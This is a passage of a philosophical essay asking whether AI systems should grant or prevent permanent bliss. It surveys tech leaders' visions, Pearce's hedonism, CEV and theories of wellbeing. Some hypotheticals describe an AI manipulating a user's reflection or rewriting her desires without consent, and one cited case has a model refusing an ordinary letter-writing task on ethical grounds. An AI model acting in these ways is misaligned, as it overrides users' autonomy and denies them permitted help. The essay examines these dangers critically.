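The standard doesn't protect people whose long-term preference is for pleasure. Its protection also depends on when the AI checks a person's preferences. The day before she gets an implant, Ann may want above all to keep seeing her daughter, and ten years later she may want only the implant. Altman doesn't specify which preference counts. He expects that at least some people will decide to "plug in" once there are good brain-computer interfaces, and doesn't seem alarmed. He would give users a lot of freedom within broad bounds set by society, but doesn't suggest what those bounds should be.

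Altman's wording resembles CEV, but he leaves the definition of collective alignment to a public conversation, whereas Yudkowsky suggests which changes of mind should count. Amodei also appeals to where human values lead. He thinks that simple intuitions such as fairness, "if taken to their logical conclusion", produce democracy and the rule of law. But he is describing a historical tendency toward a particular outcome, while CEV leaves the outcome open, even if it turns out to be permanent bliss. Amodei's argument offers no guidance for that case because he expects a different outcome.

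In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi accuses Altman of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. The criticism seems fair on dependence. Altman clearly identifies the problem with social media feeds, but his two-step plan starts with solving alignment and doesn't explain how anyone would do it.

### Letting each person decide

Mark Zuckerberg, the CEO of Meta, would leave nearly all of these decisions to the individual. In the short open letter *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he promises everyone an AI that helps them achieve their goals, "experience any adventure" and become the person they aspire to be. In a much longer letter, *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he argues that people should decide for themselves what the best life is because there is no single objective answer. He defines an aligned agent as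 one that shares the goals and values of its user, not those of the company that built it.

He has a reasonable complaint about the alternative. According to the letter, one leading model refused to help write to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. An AI with its own strong views about what is good for people could be just as high-handed about how Ann spends her evenings.

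Zuckerberg also rejects the idea of a single benevolent superintelligence. People's values conflict, so he thinks any such machine would have to favour some people over others. He prefers many agents that serve different people and keep each other in check. This would make it hard for one AI to impose bliss on the world, because other people's agents would presumably resist. The plan could still fail if one AI improved itself so quickly that it became more powerful than all the others combined. He acknowledges this danger and proposes that companies reserve most of their computing power for people's own goals.

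The plan offers much less protection against bliss that people choose. If Ann wants an implant, an agent that shares her goals has no reason to refuse, unless the implant falls outside the "legal and safety boundaries" that Zuckerberg mentions. Neither of his letters has a rule against encouraging people to overuse an agent or depend on it.

He would probably reply that no such rule is necessary. He argues that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so once billions of people are using and scrutinizing them, their makers must have solved the problem of aligning AI with individual interests. Social media feeds are a good counterexample. Huge numbers of people use them, and Meta runs some of the most popular. If Altman is right, feeds work against what their users want in the long term, so popularity can't show that a product serves its users' interests.

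Zuckerberg never mentions advertising in the 6,542-word second letter, according to PPC Land. The omission matters because a company that sells advertisements usually earns more when people spend longer with its products. Zuckerberg does plan to charge people who want more computing power, which could weaken that incentive, but he promises free versions for billions of people. He also wants agents to have a fully private mode, in which even Meta can't see what people tell them. This would protect people from surveillance but make it harder to notice that an agent was making its user dependent.

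His own examples are of people doing things. His agent plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter, and he is designing a robot with her. These are good uses of an agent, but they reflect his goals. Someone who wanted endless flattering conversation could ask for that instead.

### Keeping people in control

Mustafa Suleyman, the CEO of Microsoft AI, puts more weight on control. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) presents Microsoft's vision of "humanist superintelligence", which he defines as advanced AI that remains controllable, aligned and "firmly in service to humanity". Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that the company will put human control ahead of maximum capability.

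If people kept control, they could switch off a machine that started fitting electrodes to everyone. They would have to keep that control as the machine grew more capable, since the AI in Bostrom's story behaves well until it is too powerful to stop. Control also doesn't protect people from whoever has it. A government that wanted a contented population could order a perfectly obedient AI to make people content.

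Suleyman adds that this AI should amplify human potential. That goes a little further than control. A person in permanent bliss would use hardly any of their potential, so the AI would have a reason to offer them something else. The definition doesn't settle what the AI should do if Ann understands this and still prefers the pleasure.

### Rules for the assistants people use now

Companies also publish documents that describe how their current models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). These can affect people's lives more directly than an essay can. Anthropic uses the constitution to train Claude but warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. The January 2026 version applies to Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and some specialized models don't fully fit it.

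A rule that works for an assistant may not work for a superintelligence. Suppose an assistant must not encourage any reliance that its user would reject on reflection. Today, a user can check whether she approves of her reliance by closing the conversation, talking to a friend and thinking about how she spends her time. A superintelligence might be able to edit her brain, or argue far better than any person, and could then get her to approve of almost anything. It could make her completely dependent on it without breaking the rule. To protect her from a superintelligence, the rule would also have to limit how the AI could influence her reflection.

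In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues object that Anthropic leaves important ethical terms in Claude's constitution undefined. They recommend basing these terms on human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Doing so would give Claude firmer grounds for refusing to help anyone alter people's brains by force. The proposal resembles the bill of rights that Yudkowsky declined to write into CEV.

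By contrast, thezvi worries in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that traditional ethics is already too closely fitted to the circumstances of the past. Permanent bliss illustrates this worry. Traditional warnings against a life of pleasure are often based on harms such as ruined health and neglected children. If a machine could keep Ann healthy and bring up her daughter well, those warnings would no longer apply, and an AI that had learned its ethics from them would need another reason to advise her against the implant.

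## The case for letting people have permanent bliss

Some philosophers think an AI shouldn't look for reasons to advise Ann against the implant. They suspect that people value struggle mainly because evolution made them value it, and that safeguards meant to protect struggle would preserve a lot of avoidable misery. The best known of them is David Pearce, a British transhumanist (someone who wants people to use technology to escape the limits of human biology). But he recommends a different kind of bliss from the one an electrode provides.

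### Feeling better without going numb

Pearce's online manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) proposes using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in every creature that can feel it. He predicts that historians will be able to date the last unpleasant experience. In his essay *Wirehead Hedonism*, he guesses that it might be a minor pain in some obscure sea creature.

Pearce observes that people's moods tend to return to a personal average, the hedonic set-point. Lottery winners and newly-weds, for example, find that their joy doesn't last. He thinks natural selection favoured this because restless, discontented ancestors left more descendants. He concludes that better politics or personal success can't make people lastingly happy, but changing the genes that determine the set-point could.

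As a teenager, Pearce hoped to achieve permanent bliss with electrodes. He told the interview series *What Is It Like To Be A Philosopher?* that he was entranced to learn that the effect of electrically stimulating the brain's pleasure centres doesn't wear off, and disappointed that nobody else was enthusiastic. He came to think that any method had to keep people sensitive to information.

Pearce (2019) argues in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* that intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad news. Stimulating the brain with an electrode doesn't allow this, because it is always equally rewarding. Pearce therefore wants "information-sensitive gradients" of bliss, in which feelings still rise and fall with events but never become unpleasant. In *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (2025), an interview with Ludwig Raal, Pearce describes today's feelings as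 running from −10 to +10 and imagines replacing this with a range from +70 to +100.

Suppose Ann has a good evening with her daughter one day and a quarrel the next. The scores below are invented. The middle column shows today's scores stretched evenly to fit Pearce's range.

| | Ann today | Ann with a raised set-point | Ann with an implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evening | +6 | +94 | +100 |
| Quarrel | −6 | +76 | +100 |
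| What she gains by making up | 12 | 18 | 0 |

Unlike the implant, a raised set-point would leave Ann with a reason to pick up the phone, because she would still feel the difference between a quarrel and a good evening.

Bereavement is the harder case. If her daughter died, Ann would still feel better than anyone alive has ever felt, and many people would say that she wasn't really grieving. Pearce would answer that the dip in her mood could serve the same purposes as grief, by keeping her attention on the loss and changing how she acts. Someone who thinks that grief has to hurt will not accept this.

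Pearce often reassures people that a higher set-point need not change their values or relationships, and asks them to imagine waking up tomorrow in an extremely good mood. But he admitted in an interview with William Joy (2025) that this is "the homely story I tell a conservative audience". He expects the change to transform life beyond anything people can imagine.

### Wanting and enjoying

Olds's rat experiments suggest that a creature with unlimited pleasure would stop doing anything else. Pearce replies by distinguishing wanting something from enjoying it. On one account he gives in *Wirehead Hedonism*, the brain chemical dopamine mainly drives wanting, while the brain's own opioids produce enjoyment. Animals with unlimited cocaine, which raises dopamine, do almost nothing except take more of it and die within a month, whereas animals with unlimited heroin, an opioid, still eat and sleep.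 The rats' frenzy may therefore have come from too much wanting rather than too much pleasure.

Pearce adds that dopamine usually makes animals more exploratory and widens the range of things they find rewarding, so happier people could also be more active. He reports that among human volunteers with brain electrodes, only those who were depressed or deeply unhappy stimulated themselves compulsively.

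The distinction between wanting and enjoying also weakens one of Pearce's arguments. He says people would never get bored of stimulation, because rats never tire of it. But if the electrodes mostly reach the circuits for wanting, as he suggests to Raal, the rats show only that wanting doesn't wear off.

His best evidence that people can be very happy and still think clearly comes from hyperthymic people, who are unusually cheerful all their lives without being manic. He wants scientists to study them for hidden drawbacks before anyone tries to build a civilization of them. They show that people can live well near the top of today's range, but that is still far below +70.

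### The claim that only experience matters

A hedonistic utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible total of pleasure minus suffering, can go further than Pearce by arguing that only experience matters to the one who has it, and that people resist bliss because of status quo bias and an evolved attachment to striving. On this view, an ideal AI would ignore that resistance and produce the best experiences it could, ending with hedonium.

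The claim about experience is appealing because it's hard to say how something can harm Ann if it never affects how she feels. Pearce adds that people in agony don't have to wonder whether agony is bad, because its badness is part of what they feel. If so, the goodness of pleasure might be equally plain to anyone who feels it. He answers people who say that meaning matters more by arguing that meaning depends on mood. Severe depression drains the meaning from everything, and intensely pleasurable experiences tend to seem intensely meaningful.

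This is a good case for thinking that pleasure matters a lot, but it doesn't show that nothing else does. Pleasure may be necessary for finding meaning in life, but so is oxygen, and that doesn't make oxygen the point of life. Ann can also care whether her daughter is safe, not just whether she believes it. Yudkowsky made a similar argument when he refused the discovery pill.

A hedonist might answer that people only pursue their own pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this motivational hedonism, and Pearce treats it as only a rule of thumb. Even if it were true, it would describe what motivates people, and they could be motivated by the wrong things. The encyclopedia also describes the "paradox of hedonism", roughly the claim that people who pursue pleasure get less of it. Someone whose AI supplies pleasure would avoid this problem because they wouldn't have to pursue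 it.

### Why people recoil from bliss

Pearce spent years answering ethical objections before he decided that the main obstacle is status quo bias, a preference for how things are simply because they are that way. He asks people to imagine meeting an alien civilization whose members live their whole lives in varying degrees of bliss. He doubts that more than a tiny fraction of people would urge the aliens to bring back pain and despair. Some survey results also fit the status quo bias explanation.

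Wikipedia's article *Nick Bostrom* describes a similar check called the reversal test. Someone who thinks increasing a human trait would be bad has to say whether reducing it would be good. If they think both would be bad, they need to explain why the present level happens to be the best one.

Both tests work well against the idea that people need as much misery as they have now, but less well as a defense of the implant. Pearce's aliens have a civilization, and their feelings respond to what happens in it. If explorers instead found aliens lying motionless, feeling pleasure that isn't about anything, many people would probably want to wake one up and ask whether it had agreed to this. An electrode raises Ann's happiness, but it also cuts the link between her happiness and her life.

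Defenders of bliss also compare themselves to the pioneers of anaesthesia. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* recounts that Zurich outlawed anaesthesia because its city fathers considered pain a punishment for original sin, and that the American obstetrician Charles Meigs thought labour pains were desirable. Pearce says the religious opposition lasted little more than 15 years, and he expects resistance to ending emotional pain to fade too, though more slowly. The comparison is fair for pain, but people in permanent bliss never come out of it to say whether they are glad they had it, as surgical patients can after an anaesthetic.

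In *Wirehead Hedonism*, Pearce suggests that disgust at wireheading is a product of evolution, which attached feelings to ideas when doing so helped genes to spread. But evolution also explains why people like pleasure. If an evolutionary origin discredits the love of striving, it should discredit the love of pleasure as well. The hedonist can reply that people know pleasure is good by feeling it, whatever its origin. That reply won't satisfy someone who doubts that only experience matters, so the argument from evolution is weak on its own.

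If resistance to permanent bliss really is a bias, hedonists can hope that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would correct for it, though they may fear that CEV's vetoes would protect it.

### From better lives to hedonium

Pearce argues that once technology is advanced enough, classical utilitarianism seems to require people to convert all the matter they can reach into "utilitronium", another word for hedonium. Self-copying probes would spread it across the galaxy and beyond at close to the speed of light. Utilitarians should value future pleasure as much as present pleasure, so they would have a duty to work towards this outcome even if it were thousands of years away.

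One gap in the argument is that hedonium isn't good for Ann. If only experience matters to her, the AI should improve her experiences, and taking her apart to make something else feel wonderful doesn't do that. To justify hedonium, the hedonist also has to assume that pleasure counts equally wherever it occurs, and that an AI may replace one mind with another that feels more pleasure.

Pearce considers the objection that people would lose themselves in such bliss. He replies that people rarely complain about losing their sense of self during an orgasm, and mostly wish it lasted longer. This is true, but their sense of self returns afterwards, which it might not do if the bliss were permanent.

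Pearce doesn't fully accept the utilitarian argument because he is a negative utilitarian. He thinks the only moral aim is to prevent suffering, and he counts happiness only as a tiebreaker. To show what is wrong with adding up pleasure and pain, he imagines a genie who offers him enormous and growing pleasure in return for another person's growing agony. A classical utilitarian would have to accept the offer if the pleasure grew fast enough, but Pearce would refuse.

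His own theory also has an alarming result. He would press a switch that ended all suffering by ending all life, if one existed, although in practice he wants the law to treat life as sacred. He and Raal agree that a universe of hedonium would be better than a lifeless one.

Pearce also questions whether hedonium would feel the way its makers intended. A vast number of tiny, separate pleasures might be very different from pleasure in one unified mind, and nobody knows how brains produce that unity. Pearce holds a minority view that ordinary digital computers can't produce this unity. If he is right, an AI that filled the universe with software meant to be blissful would have made nothing of value, even by a hedonist's standards.

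Several writers propose dividing the universe. Pearce would keep a small region of intelligent, happy beings surrounded by hedonium. Baum and Owe's *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (2022) proposes preserving Earth and its surroundings for existing life and using everything else to produce as much moral value as possible. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom leans towards a similar division, in which people might keep the Milky Way and leave a hundred billion other galaxies for pleasure.

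At that ratio, hedonists would give up only about 0.000000001% of what they want. Pearce expects most people not to mind, since they wouldn't care what happened to a rock on the far side of the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares would object because they consider such galaxies a tragedy. An AI that cared only about total pleasure would want the last galaxy too, so it would keep the bargain only if it also cared about something else or somebody could make it comply.

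*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that digital minds might benefit from resources far more than people do, and that naively respecting their interests could be disastrous for humanity.

### Wireheading on a daily cycle

*Wireheading Done Right* (2016) tries to design permanent bliss that leaves people able to function. It distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. Fast euphoria is the thrill of stimulants, exercise or anticipation. Slow euphoria comes from opioids, a massage or hugging someone you love. Spiritual euphoria concerns the big picture, and people look for it in philosophy, prayer and psychedelic drugs.

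Drugs don't produce lasting bliss because their effects weaken with use and withdrawal brings the opposite feeling. Brain electrodes apparently avoid both problems, but some people who have them neglect food, sleep and their children. Staying in one kind of euphoria is risky even without these side effects. For example, methamphetamine may leave someone who is saving to retire in 2059 unable to think of herself as existing beyond the next few hours.

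The proposed solution is to rewire the brain so that feeling one kind of euphoria temporarily dulls it and makes a different kind easier to reach. Two imaginary characters, Link and Leona, work with intense zest in the morning, have strange and creative experiences in the afternoon, and relax completely at night. They always feel good but are never compelled to stay in one state. They also need an accurate picture of their surroundings, the ability to escape mental loops, and something useful to offer others. Otherwise they would lose out to "pure replicators", beings that put everything into surviving and copying themselves and don't care how anyone feels.

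This is a much better life than the rats had. But the main changes in Link and Leona's feelings are designed to follow a daily rhythm. If Ann followed the same cycle, she might have a blissfully creative afternoon on the day her daughter stopped speaking to her. She would know about the quarrel, but unless her feelings also responded to it, she would still be wireheaded, though with more varied feelings. Pearce's gradients avoid this because they change in response to events.

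The argument for keeping people capable also depends on competition. Link and Leona's community would earn its living by discovering new states of mind and selling the knowledge. If a benevolent superintelligence kept the pure replicators in check and provided for everyone, the community's members wouldn't need to be useful, and the case for avoiding simpler kinds of bliss would be weaker.

### A letter from a happier self

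Bostrom has praised pleasure warmly, though he isn't a hedonist. His *Letter from Utopia* (2008) is written as a letter to a living human from a possible future self, who asks for help coming into existence. The future self writes that a few grains of pleasure are worth more than a king's treasure, and says of life in Utopia, "We sprinkle it in our tea."

Pleasure is only one of the three transformations the letter urges. The others are longer life and greater powers of mind. The letter's writer has read every library and has thoughts that no human could form. Its pleasures have content, and it compares them to rain in which each drop calls up a whole world. An implant would provide part of the pleasure and could make greater powers of mind pointless.

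The letter also warns that all emotions have a function, so removing the painful ones carelessly could damage the rest of the mind. Bostrom writes that "fools will build fools' paradises" and recommends that people go easy on redesigning their feelings until they are wise enough to do it well. A wireheaded person might write as happily as the future self who narrates the letter, but would have little to describe except the feeling.

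### How far the defenders of bliss would go

Most of these writers would not put today's people in permanent, contentless pleasure. Pearce says even strict classical utilitarians should work for gradients of intelligent bliss for the foreseeable future. He calls drugs and electrodes "dirty and inelegant stopgaps", but he objects to ethical rules that stop doctors from offering electrodes to depressed patients whom other treatments haven't helped. He told Raal it would be repugnant to retreat into an experience machine while the world still has profound problems. Once people have solved those problems, he sees no objection, and he would love to enter one in his old age.

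*The Hedonistic Imperative* is more permissive about the distant future, when Pearce thinks lifelong raw ecstasy will be a legitimate choice for those who want it. He is less reassuring about people who would rather stay as they are. When Joy asked him whether human minds have a place in the future, he said no, and that archaic humans should be "reprogrammed or retired". If a benevolent AI took this literally, it would need a rule about consent.

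The agreement between hedonists and everyone else may also be temporary. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that people with very different values all support health, wealth and autonomy today because these are useful for almost any goal. A hedonist wants people to be healthy and free partly because they would otherwise be miserable. If an AI could keep them in bliss without health or freedom, the hedonist would need another reason to care about either.

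The same is true of Pearce's gradients. He wants feelings to carry information because people need it to learn, act and look after the world. If a superintelligence did all of that for them, uniform pleasure would no longer put anyone in danger, and a hedonist would have little reason to keep the dips in pleasure.

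## Which theory of wellbeing each vision depends on

Yudkowsky values challenge and discovery for their own sake, so unlike a hedonist, he would object to removing Pearce's dips in pleasure even if the dips led to nothing useful. He and a hedonist could agree about everything an implant would do to Ann and still disagree about whether it would be good for her.

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is ultimately good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates another kind of good with a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but isn't good for the painting. Some objections to universal bliss are also about something other than wellbeing. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky writes that turning into a pleasure centre in a vat would be "a waste of humanity's potential". Someone could agree and still think the people in the vats were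 as well off as possible.

The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) follows the philosopher Derek Parfit's usual division of theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against this division and proposes a broader one. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom wrote with Parfit's categories in mind, so their views fit them only roughly.

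### Where each vision fits

CEV is closest to an idealized desire theory, and Muehlhauser and Helm place it in that family. Some philosophers in this family ask what a fully informed version of a person would advise the real person to do, rather than what the informed version would want for herself. For example, someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would already know and so wouldn't want to look it up. CEV does something similar, since the AI models a better-informed Ann to help the actual one.

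But CEV isn't itself a theory of wellbeing. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and the LessWrong contributor crazy88 point out that philosophers use idealized desires to define what is good for a person, while CEV uses them to find out. CEV can therefore make some mistakes and still be useful, whereas a definition has to be right in every case. Yudkowsky writes that CEV has "no moral authority", and that he wouldn't feel obliged to change his mind if it disagreed with him. He also expects it to adopt any moral argument that everyone with an open mind would accept. If there were such an argument for hedonism, CEV would become hedonist, though he doubts that any theory will win this way.

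Yudkowsky also has a theory to go with the method of CEV, which Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* sets out separately as an account of what people mean by "right". The theory covers more than wellbeing, and so does CEV, because people want many things that don't benefit them personally. Even if everyone concluded that only pleasure was good for them, they might still want promises kept and discoveries made, and CEV would count those wishes too.

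CEV also departs from desire theory when it relies on wishes that people would form only after long reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire theory should say that people benefit only from getting things they actually want. Fred already wants the diamond, so giving him box B fulfils a desire he has. But if Ann has no interest in mathematics today and would come to love it only after several centuries of thought, an AI that steered her into mathematics now would not fulfil any desire she has. If this benefits her anyway, mathematics must be good for her for some other reason, and the wishes she would eventually form are only evidence of that. In such cases, CEV is more like a way of discovering what belongs on an objective list.

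Fun Theory reads like such a list. It includes novelty, challenge, real friends and lasting consequences, and it requires each life to keep getting better. Some philosophers similarly argue that a life that improves is better than one that gets worse, even if both contain the same total amount of good. But Yudkowsky presents the items as things he and other people value. A perfectionist, by contrast, would say that knowledge is good for people because acquiring it perfects human nature.

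The encyclopedia separates the question of which things are good for people from the question of what makes them good. A hedonist and a desire theorist could agree that pleasant experiences are the only good things, but the hedonist thinks they are good because they are pleasant, and the desire theorist thinks they are good because people want them. Yudkowsky answers the first question like an objective-list theorist and the second more like a desire theorist. He therefore has to explain why his list should stay the same if what people want changes.

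*Deep Utopia* is pluralist. It treats pleasure as one of several goods, and Bostrom doesn't say how much each is worth. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon might defend this omission, because he thinks comparisons between goods depend too much on context for any general theory. The encyclopedia replies that people do compare them, for instance when deciding whether to take a well-paid job far from friends and family.

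Pearce is close to hedonism, though he gives the prevention of suffering absolute priority over adding pleasure.

The AI developers have said less about which theory of wellbeing they rely on. Zuckerberg comes closest to a theory of actual desires, since his agents would serve whatever goals their users have. Altman's standard is what people want over the long term, which is a modest version of a theory of idealized desires.

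### Three versions of Ann

Three invented cases show how much the choice of theory matters. In the first, Ann asks for an implant, understanding what it does, and spends her life in bliss that isn't about anything. In the second, she lives happily in a simulation that she believes is real, with a copy of her daughter that has no mind. In the third, an AI alters her brain without asking her, so that she wants only bliss, and then gives it to her.

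| Theory | Ann chose contentless bliss | Ann is happy in a simulation she thinks is real | An AI made Ann want only bliss, then supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism (closest to Pearce) | Well off | Well off | Well off |
| Actual desires (closest to Zuckerberg) | Well off, if she wanted bliss most | Badly off wherever she wanted the real thing | Well off by her new desires |
| Idealized desires (closest to CEV) | Depends on what she would want if better informed | Badly off, if she would want the truth | Badly off, if her old wishes are the ones that count |
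| Objective list (closest to Fun Theory and *Deep Utopia*) | Has pleasure but little else | Has some of the goods | Has pleasure but little else |
| Hybrid theory | Badly off, because she enjoys nothing worthwhile | Has some of the goods | Badly off, and hard to help |

### When she chose it

A hedonist has no grounds for saying that contentless bliss is bad for Ann, whether or not she agreed to it. John Stuart Mill might reply that such bliss is a poor sort of pleasure, however intense, because he thought some pleasures were better in kind than others. On his view, the pleasure of reading Shakespeare was worth more than any amount of basic animal pleasure. But if that pleasure is better because it is nobler, then something besides pleasantness makes a life go well, and Mill is arguably no longer a hedonist.

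Under a theory of actual desires, Ann's request counts heavily in favour of the implant. Economists often treat people's choices as showing what they want, so on their approach her request almost settles the matter. A more careful desire theorist would also count her wish to see her daughter, which the implant frustrates. But if she wanted the implant more, the theory still favours it.

Idealized theories allow that Ann may have misunderstood her options. The encyclopedia describes an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he doesn't know what life as a cook or a gardener would be like. He might have been happier outside. The example applies to both sides of the argument about bliss, because Ann may not understand what she is giving up, and her neighbour, who refuses an implant, has never felt anything like the bliss it would bring.

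But more information may not change Ann's mind. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for her, so they would have to say the same about a life of bliss for Ann if she still wanted it once she was fully informed. An objective-list theorist can say that both women are missing something, whatever they want.

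### When she thinks it is real

Ann's simulated life has plenty of content, so hedonists and their critics disagree about it for a different reason. Hedonism implies that if her life feels exactly like a good life outside the simulation, it is equally good. Some hedonists try to avoid this result by arguing that actually writing a novel is a different experience from seeming to write one, even if nobody could feel the difference. But if facts that Ann can't detect can change what her experience is, they could just as well directly affect how good her life is.

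A stronger reply is that people's preference for reality is useful to them. Given the paradox of hedonism, they probably enjoy reading and games more if they believe these matter apart from the pleasure. A hedonist can therefore explain why people would think reality matters even if it didn't. This is a reason not to treat the experience machine as a quick refutation of hedonism, though it doesn't show that people are wrong to think reality matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns against treating the thought experiment as a quick refutation.

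Desire theory gives a clearer objection, because Ann wants to be close to her daughter and she isn't, whatever she believes. But an engineer could easily build a machine that measured satisfaction by asking people whether they had what they wanted. Ann would say yes, and the machine would give the simulation a perfect score.

The objective list gives a mixed result. Ann's friendships in the simulation are false, and she is wrong about most of her life. But if she proves a theorem there, the proof is valid and she has found it herself. If other people were connected to the same simulation, she could also have real friends. She would then be missing much less than a wireheaded person, and her main loss would be not knowing where she was.

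Yudkowsky writes in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* that the presence of an outside "puppet master" can change how he values an otherwise identical outcome. He would therefore object to an AI secretly steering Ann through a real life with real people, as well as to the missing daughter.

### When an AI changed what she wants

Altering Ann's desires is the hardest case for desire theories. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the philosopher David Chalmers's warning about an AI that ensures "our values are fulfilled by changing our values". After the change, Ann wants bliss and has it, so a theory based only on her present desires gives no grounds for objecting.

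Looking at Ann's whole life helps only in some versions of the theory. Parfit imagined a free, always available drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for another dose every morning. Going without it is painful. If a life goes better the more fulfilled desires it contains, people have a reason to become addicted. The altered Ann is in a similar position, except that she also feels pleasure.

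Parfit's example suggests giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole. Before the alteration, Ann didn't want to become someone who cared only about bliss, and that wish could outweigh thousands of small satisfactions afterwards. But the AI can rewrite this kind of desire too. If Ann had her old wishes for forty years and lives with the new ones for a thousand, a defender of this priority has to explain why the forty years should count for more.

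Yudkowsky would judge the change by the values people have before it happens. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, he writes that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want CEV to treat that as a reason to give him any. He wants CEV to use his present values, including to judge whether it would be good for him to acquire new desires and have them fulfilled. Arbital applies the same idea to morality. What a person means by "right" at a given time stays fixed, so an AI that rewired Ann wouldn't make bliss right in the sense she originally meant.

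This protects Ann, but it's less helpful for people who have never wanted anything except bliss. If an AI created such people, they would have no earlier wishes to override. Under CEV, people alive today could object to creating them, but a desire theorist couldn't say that their lives were going badly.

An objective-list theorist could say that people designed for bliss lack something good, such as friendship, as long as the same list applies to everyone. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers want a single account of wellbeing for every being that can be well or badly off, which would include animals and perhaps AI systems. Others think humans and non-humans need different accounts. On their view, people designed for bliss might count as a new kind of being, and lacking friendship might be no worse for them than it is for an oyster. Perfectionists are especially vulnerable to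 this argument. If knowledge is good because it perfects human nature, an AI that changed human nature might also change what is good.

### The charge of paternalism

The objective list theory gives the firmest grounds for rejecting contentless bliss, but critics call it elitist because it defines what is good for people independently of what they want or enjoy. This worry is more serious when a superintelligence might act on the list, because it could refuse Ann her implant and send her to make friends.

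One reply is that judging a life is separate from interfering with it. A person can have a very demanding idea of the good life and still believe that nobody should force it on anyone, and some readers think this was Mill's position. Stephen Darwall suggests that what is good for someone is what a person who cared about her ought to want for her sake. On this account of wellbeing, Ann's daughter could want her mother to have friends instead of an implant without thinking she had any right to stop her from choosing it.

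This reply succeeds, but it gives up much of the list's protection. If the AI may only tell Ann that she is making a mistake, she can still choose permanent bliss. The AI might do more than advise her by declining to make the implant, without preventing her from getting one elsewhere. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that he would decline to help people get certain things even if they coherently wanted them, and that CEV could properly do the same.

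Objective-list theorists can also put autonomy on the list, meaning an informed and reflective person's control over her own life. Autonomy would then give the AI a reason to respect Ann's request, but also a reason to refuse it, because permanent bliss would end her control over her life. A temporary implant would reduce the conflict, provided Ann could still think clearly about stopping when the time came.

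Hedonists are open to the same charge. If only pleasure is good for Ann's neighbour, an AI acting in his best interests would have a reason to fit an implant against his will. He would presumably be glad afterwards, whereas Ann might spend the rest of her life resenting a refusal. This contrast makes the hedonist's interference look kinder than it is, because the implant would make the neighbour glad whatever he had wanted before.

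### Enjoying what is worth enjoying

Hybrid theories are meant to keep the list of goods without the élitism. On these theories, friendship and knowledge benefit only the people who enjoy or want them. Such theories satisfy the resonance constraint, the requirement that nothing can benefit a person unless she has some positive attitude to it, or would have one if she were rational and informed. An AI following a hybrid theory wouldn't make Ann go to the opera if she hated it.

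Yudkowsky's view of scientific discovery is close to this position, because he wants both the real achievement and the joy. Bostrom's second defence, in which people take pleasure in beauty or truth, has the same structure. But he also counts pleasure as good by itself, which a strict hybrid theorist would not.

The strict version rules out contentless bliss, because Ann isn't enjoying anything worthwhile. It also implies that her pleasure does her no good, which is hard to believe. A milder version gives plain pleasure a small value, but small values can add up. The encyclopedia describes a soul who must choose between eighty years as a human and a life of any length as an oyster with faint pleasures. Suppose a good human year is worth 100 points and a year of plain pleasure is worth 1. The human life comes to 8,000 points, so the oyster's is better if it lasts more than 8,000 years. Many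 people would still choose the human life. The problem is smaller for Ann, because an AI that could keep her alive in bliss for that long could presumably keep her alive just as long outside that state, and each year would be worth more.

Hybrid theories are still partly open to the charge of paternalism, because they imply that Ann's chosen bliss is a mistake and somebody has to decide which things are worth enjoying. They also have more trouble than a plain objective list once an AI has altered her mind. If Ann can no longer enjoy friendship, giving her friends won't benefit her, unless the theory counts what she would enjoy with her old mind. To help her, the AI would first have to change her back, which she doesn't want.

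## Would better-informed people choose permanent pleasure?

If informed desires determine what is good for a person, we still need to know whether Ann would want contentless bliss if she knew more. An AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would have to answer that question for everybody. The AI would need no rule against permanent bliss if better-informed people would refuse it, but if they would welcome it, nothing in the initial dynamic would prevent it.

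### Why they might refuse

The case for expecting better-informed people to refuse permanent pleasure starts from the fact that people already want things other than pleasant feelings. Ann, for example, wants her daughter to be safe, not just to believe that she is. Learning more corrects people's mistakes, but caring about a daughter isn't one, and no discovery about brains or evolution could show otherwise. Ann also has to judge any change to what she cares about by what she cares about now. Permanent bliss would end her interest in her daughter, and she would count that against it.

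Yudkowsky describes the third step from his own experience. He doesn't blindly accept new parts of himself when he discovers them, because he is "compelled to judge" his "compulsions". He wants CEV to extrapolate this habit.

The argument is fairly strong for a person who learns a few new facts, but weaker for someone who learns everything a superintelligence knows and thinks for the equivalent of centuries. Each change of mind could look reasonable by her standards at the time and also shift those standards a little. She might end up with views she would have refused to adopt all at once.

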